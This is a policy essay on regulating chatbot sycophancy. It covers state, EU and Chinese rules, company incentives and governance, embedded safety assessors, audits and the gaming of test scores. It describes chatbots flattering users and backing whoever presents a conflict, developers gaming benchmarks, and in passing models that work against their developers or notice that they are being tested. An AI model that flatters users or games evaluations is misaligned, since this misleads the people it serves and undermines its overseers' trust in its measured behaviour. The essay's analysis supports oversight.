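The New York law does not define flattery or sycophancy. If a 16-year-old asks whether she was right to stop speaking to a friend who had posted her private messages, the reply "You were right to be upset" may be flattery or a fair answer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

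Other items on the list could discourage candour. The law bans answers framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, so "I think you owe her an apology" may be as unlawful as flattery. The developer could instead have the chatbot ask how the friend would describe what happened, which is a better answer. It could also have the chatbot refuse to talk to minors about their friendships, which would leave the teenager without help.

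The ban on using personal matters that a user shared in an earlier session, or more than twelve hours earlier, is much clearer. It may reduce sycophancy more than the clause that mentions it explicitly, since models agree with a user more when they have a description of that user. It would also stop a tutoring chatbot from remembering that a pupil gets anxious about exams.

The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it would in effect keep minors away from educational and research tools. The attorney general can reduce this risk by issuing regulations with examples, and it would help to include conversations in which the chatbot should agree with the user.

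### Audits and "reasonable measures" elsewhere

Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These laws usually require operators to take "reasonable measures" against risks to minors such as romantic attachment or excessive praise, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Washington State's 2026 law, for example, covers praise designed to prolong use, which is a reason a company might want its chatbot to praise users. A requirement to take reasonable measures is easier to comply with than a flat ban, but harder to enforce.

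California added a second law in September 2026. Levy reports that it requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. The law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour toward children and requires better parental controls. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, adds that the state's new measures limit chatbot sessions. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January.

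OpenAI welcomed the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site. That support may mean the law requires little of OpenAI, but a developer can also gain from a rule that binds its rivals.

An audit could examine the metric if auditors asked the right questions. Georgetown Law suggests asking, for example, whether the company has A/B tested how sycophantic behaviour affects retention, and how it separates accuracy from user satisfaction during training. No law in the table requires a developer to answer these questions.

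### Europe and China

The EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, so regulators need not prove that the developer intended the distortion. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The harm may be to "another person", so the ban covers harm to the man's partner, which is rare among these rules.

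However, the thresholds are high. Regulators would have to treat ordinary agreement as a manipulative technique and a longer quarrel as significant harm, and they would also have to show that he would otherwise have acted differently. The ban is a much better fit for a chatbot that urges someone to stop taking medication. A small company's fine is capped at the lower of the two amounts, so a companion app with a turnover of 20 million euros would risk at most 1.4 million euros.

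The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, unfair personalisation and interfaces that trick people. The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law estimated that unfair online practices cost consumers at least 7.9 billion euros a year. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, so the Act can't bind chatbot companies yet.

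In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that address design goals more directly. They would bar providers from designing a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. They would also prohibit services that damage people's relationships. After two hours of continuous use, a service would have to remind the user to pause. Regulators could suspend a service that refused to comply with the rules.

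A rule about design goals addresses what a chatbot is rewarded for more directly than any warning does. It could apply to a company that trained its chatbot to maximise the number of users who return each day, even before anyone was harmed. But companies seldom write down that they want dependent users, and the draft has no test for when a chatbot has damaged a relationship. It would also require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, which is troubling where the state has wide access to companies' data.

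### Free speech

American courts more readily accept laws that require a company to disclose plain facts than laws that restrict what it may say. This helps explain why legislators have favoured notices, even though other rules might do more. In 2023 and again in 2025, federal judges blocked California's 2022 law on designing websites for children.

A ban on flattery restricts speech based on its content, so a court that treated a chatbot's answers as protected speech would probably require the state to show that no narrower rule would work. New York can point to the special need to protect minors. A similar ban for adults would be much harder to defend, since many adults want sympathy and know what they are getting. Balkin's comparison with professionals offers limited help, because the Supreme Court declined in 2018 to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

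A rule on training might have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that platforms express themselves when they apply their own standards to what they show. It left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. By analogy, a developer that trains a chatbot on written principles could claim that the answers express its views, while a developer that rewards whatever answers users like would have a weaker claim. A law could therefore forbid companies to train on minors' thumbs-up ratings without prohibiting any particular message.

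### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court. The order also called for a bill that would override state laws, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states were still legislating six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

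According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House proposed in June 2026 that Congress block state AI laws in exchange for passing federal measures on children's online safety, digital replicas of people and age verification. Free speech groups objected. Despite this offer and the September Senate draft, Congress had done little to regulate AI by late October, as Levy noted.

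The effect of any such bill on sycophancy depends heavily on its details. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the three-year ban in the June House draft as covering state laws "targeting the development of AI models". State rules on break reminders and age checks would probably have survived, because they concern how companies offer a chatbot. A law on whether developers may train on thumbs-up ratings concerns development, so the draft would probably have blocked it.

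## Company governance and outside checks

A product team decides which version of a chatbot people get. Fines, damages, taxes and legal duties fall on the company, so they change that decision only if the company passes them on to the team.

### Targets and pay

Suppose the developer in the running example pays for all the harm. It keeps 9 dollars per user with the candid chatbot and 7 with the agreeable one, so it should prefer the candid one. But if the product team gets a bonus of 1% of earnings before damages, and the legal department pays the damages, the team gets 10 cents per user for the candid version and 12 for the agreeable one. The team then has a reason to pick the agreeable version, even though it leaves the company 2 dollars per user worse off.

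The company could deduct the damages before it calculates the bonus, but it pays bonuses within a year, and a lawsuit can take several. If managers expect to bear only half of the later deductions, because they may have changed jobs by then, both versions earn them the same. After the financial crisis, British regulators dealt with a similar problem by making banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for years and reclaim money if misconduct came to light.

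None of this helps with harm that nobody charges the company for, such as the harm to the partner. To address that, the board would have to reward something other than profit. In 2024, after serious security failures, Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. Directors judge that part themselves, which suits a goal that is hard to measure. A simpler option, which follows from Holmström and Milgrom's result, is to stop paying bonuses for growth.

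Georgetown Law asks AI companies who is accountable for sycophancy and how those people are paid. OpenAI and Anthropic have published very little in reply.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Which executive answers for sycophancy? | No public answer | No public answer |
| Does that person's pay depend on user growth? | No public answer, though Altman said in 2023 that he owned no shares in the company | No public answer |
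| Do staff targets include sycophancy? | No public answer, though a leaked memo set a target for daily users | No public answer |
| Which tests does the company run? | Published scores for GPT-5 | Published scores, and a free testing tool called Petri |
| How does sycophancy affect retention and sales? | No public answer | No public answer |

Stock market rules require listed companies such as Meta and Alphabet to explain how they pay their top executives, but not how a chatbot team's targets work.

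The last question in the table matters most to anyone setting a charge. OpenAI reported how much less often GPT-5 flattered people in A/B tests, but not whether those people came back less often. Data on return visits would show roughly how much a company earns from flattery, and so how large a charge would make flattery unprofitable.

### Who can stop a launch

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

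Someone with the power to delay or stop a model's release also needs a reason to use it. Her colleagues can show her the users lost by delaying a good model, but nobody can show her the harm prevented by stopping a bad one, such as quarrels it would have prolonged. One remedy is to require anyone who overrides a warning to sign a written explanation. Company lawyers may object because the explanation could be used in court, but that risk would also make an executive more hesitant to sign.

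The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI foundation's board can halt a release even when the company's own risk rules would allow it, under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it had to consider chatbots' effects on mental health, among other things. He would not say whether it had ever stopped or delayed a model. If it has never done so, OpenAI may be fixing problems before they reach the committee, or the committee may see too little of what the testers see.

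### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of any Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to oversee its central risks. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar argument could apply to a company whose main product advises a billion people. But the duty is easy to meet on paper, and any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

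OpenAI and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Those people can't sue to enforce this duty unless they are shareholders, and shareholders in an unlisted company must hold at least 2% of the shares between them to sue. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, a 2% stake was worth $10 billion.

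OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is stricter on safety and security questions, where the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The directors largely decide whether a chatbot's agreeable answer about a user's quarrel counts as a safety question.

### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that is supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. At OpenAI it is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

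| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the board | Appoints and can remove all the company's directors | Elects some directors, rising in stages to a majority |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | No published veto |
| Who can overrule it | The attorneys general can enforce its charitable mission and the 2025 terms | A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without its consent |
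| Known use of its power | Fired Altman in 2023, under an earlier structure, and took him back within five days | Chose directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025 |

OpenAI's arrangement is formally stronger than Anthropic's, but it also depends heavily on who does the overseeing. When the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were meant to oversee. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from management. Their appointments show that they can choose directors, but not that those directors would refuse a profitable launch.

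The firing of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board is the best evidence of what happens when a board confronts a chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees owned a share of OpenAI's future profits and would soon have a chance to sell some of it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, and few people noticed until reporters found the filing in 2025.

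The sceptics are probably right about decisions that threaten a company's survival or its staff's fortunes. A legal form can allow directors to give up profit, but they still have to raise billions from investors who can refuse. The sceptics' case is weaker for smaller sacrifices. In the earlier example of a chatbot with adjustable agreeableness, moving from the most profitable level to the best one for society cost 50 cents per user and prevented a dollar of harm. A sacrifice that small seems unlikely to make 700 people resign, and directors who wanted to make it could do so if someone gave them the figures.

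### Employees who report problems

Much of what outsiders know about the April 2025 launch comes from employees who took a risk by talking to reporters. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and could cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees who report dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The law's protection mainly covers reports of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. A tester's concern that a new model is too eager to please would not be a risk of that kind.

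More general laws protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Until recently, flattering users broke no law, but New York's ban on sycophancy toward minors will give employees a violation to report if their company ignores it. Employees may therefore help enforce the design laws even if the attorney general rarely sues. An employee concerned only about the effect on adults' relationships would still have little protection.

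### What an auditor would need

An auditor checking whether a company rewards flattery would start with the training data. With the users' ratings and the reward model, she could calculate the mixed-pair bias statistic, which shows whether raters prefer undeserved agreement. She would also need to know how much weight each reward has in training.

The auditor could next examine the company's A/B tests. Suppose the agreeable version wrongly sides with the user in 25% of quarrels and the candid version does so in 5%. If the auditor could judge each answer correctly, fewer than 100 conversations per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. She could then compare that difference with return visits in the same tests and see whether the company tends to launch the more flattering version.

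The effects on people's lives are much harder to measure. In the earlier example, undeserved agreement raised the chance of a longer quarrel from 20% to 24%. Because the two versions differ in only a fifth of their answers, the share of long quarrels would differ by 0.8 percentage points. An auditor would need to follow about 40,000 quarrels per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. She would also have to ask the partners, who would first need to learn about the conversations and agree to take part. She could reach that many people only with the developer's help.

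### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

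| Assessor | What it examines | Could it find harm to users? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, starting with how far AI speeds up the company's research | Not in its first report |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Possibly, if it chose to look for flattery |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Unlikely |
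| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Only if they ask about it |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and exploitation of flawed rewards | Most likely, since some flattery is manipulative |

None of the published terms mentions A/B test results, retention or what happens to users afterwards. The omission follows from how the companies see the purpose of outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined that purpose as checking claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Four small teams can't examine everything, and a model that sabotages its developer could do far more damage than one that flatters a user about a quarrel.

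Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI will give them training data, intermediate versions of models and records of changes to the training for this. An auditor could use similar methods and much the same material to test the claim that training does not encourage undeserved agreement.

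### What assessors may see and publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. In an early test of this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Redactions removed almost nothing important from METR's earlier review of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The difference may simply be that deeper access turns up more secrets. Audits of sycophancy could face the same problem, since the weight a company gives to users' ratings is central to an audit and also useful to rivals.

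OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and bars it from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the full report, so it can act on passages that the public never sees.

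Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that hackers could exploit. But publishing the finding that a model flatters its users doesn't help anyone do harm, and delaying it mostly keeps users from discounting the model's praise.

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In April 2025, staff reportedly discussed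 the new model's sycophancy on Slack while its formal tests looked good, so an assessor working under the present terms could have read every test result and missed the warning. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Revoking it would at least be public and embarrassing, which gives METR some leverage. But no assessor in the table can block a launch, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

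Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Examiners have access and legal powers, yet they can still miss harm to customers. Wells Fargo set its branch staff such high sales targets that they opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. In 2017, the bank's federal regulator reviewed its own work and found that in 2010 its examiners had asked a senior executive about 700 complaints of gamed sales incentives but had failed to follow up. The examiners were mostly looking for threats to the bank itself.

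### Tests that anyone can run

Outsiders can also test a chatbot without the company's permission. Georgetown Law lists several public tests for sycophancy, but they measure different things. SycEval measures how a model responds when its answers on mathematics and medicine are challenged, while DarkBench checks for manipulative behavior such as flattering users and trying to keep them talking. A good result on mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will affect people other than the user, such as the user's partner.

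In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested models by describing the same moral conflict twice, once from each side, so the results didn't depend on one party's account. In 48% of cases, the models' answers put whichever party was presenting the conflict in the right. Both parties can be partly right, but a model that just backs whoever is typing is not assessing the conflict. A regulator could run this test without reading private conversations.

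Competing developers can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the summer of 2025. Anthropic reported that all but one of the models it tested, including its own, had some trouble with sycophancy.

Outside testers often reach the model through its developer API, without the memory and hidden instructions that shape its answers in the app. They can get around this by opening ordinary accounts and using them for several weeks, but they still won't learn why the model flatters people or whether the company knew. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a model may notice it is being tested, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model.

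### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the targets.

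This approach suits a problem like sycophancy, where nobody yet knows the best test. But the government must be able to measure the outcome. If it can measure only a score, the private regulators will compete to produce good scores. Developers would also prefer the most lenient regulator, so much depends on how quickly the government can spot one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who picks and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits at 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a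 plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. A levy on chatbot developers could pay for similar audits, and the state could assign the auditors.

Several American state bills draw on the idea of licensed private oversight. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. It stalled in committee that year. Offering this protection is risky if the certificate is easy to get. If both versions in the running example could get a certificate that removed the liability, the developer would go back to the agreeable version.

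### Purchasing standards

Large customers can set conditions on what they buy without a new law. In 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power, and manufacturers soon made power saving a normal feature of computers for all buyers. A 2025 executive order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies, schools and health services could add a test for undeserved agreement.

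The comparison with computers is imperfect because a manufacturer saves money by building one kind of machine, whereas a developer can use a few lines of instructions to make the same model candid for a government office and agreeable for the public. Buyers could insist that the standard cover the consumer version too, but a school district would have little power to make OpenAI agree.

### When the score becomes the target

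Once a score affects sales, certificates or bonuses, companies will try to improve it, and they may find it easier to do so without improving the chatbot. A company can appear to make progress by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Suppose it has 20 versions that all agree undeservedly 25% of the time, and tests each on 1,000 different prompts. The scores will vary a little by chance, and the best will typically be about 22.5%.

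*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on LM Arena before it released Llama 4. Meta then promoted the high ranking of a version that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download. An auditor can prevent this by making a company register every version it tests and by buying the released product the way a customer would.

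OpenAI trained GPT-5 on sycophancy scores, but a model trained to score well with one grader may also learn what that grader misses. An outside auditor therefore needs a separate grader and prompts that the developer has never seen. The auditor would have to replace the prompts regularly and perhaps publish the old ones so that others could check the work.

Even a secret test measures only what its designers thought to include. A developer can pass a test that counts flattering words without making the chatbot agree with users less, and can pass one that counts agreement by making the chatbot say that there are two sides to everything. Occasional studies of what happens to users and their partners would be much harder to game, and could show whether a better score still means less harm. But such a study would need 40,000 quarrels per version, so nobody will run one for every update, and the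 companies whose help is needed have not yet offered it.
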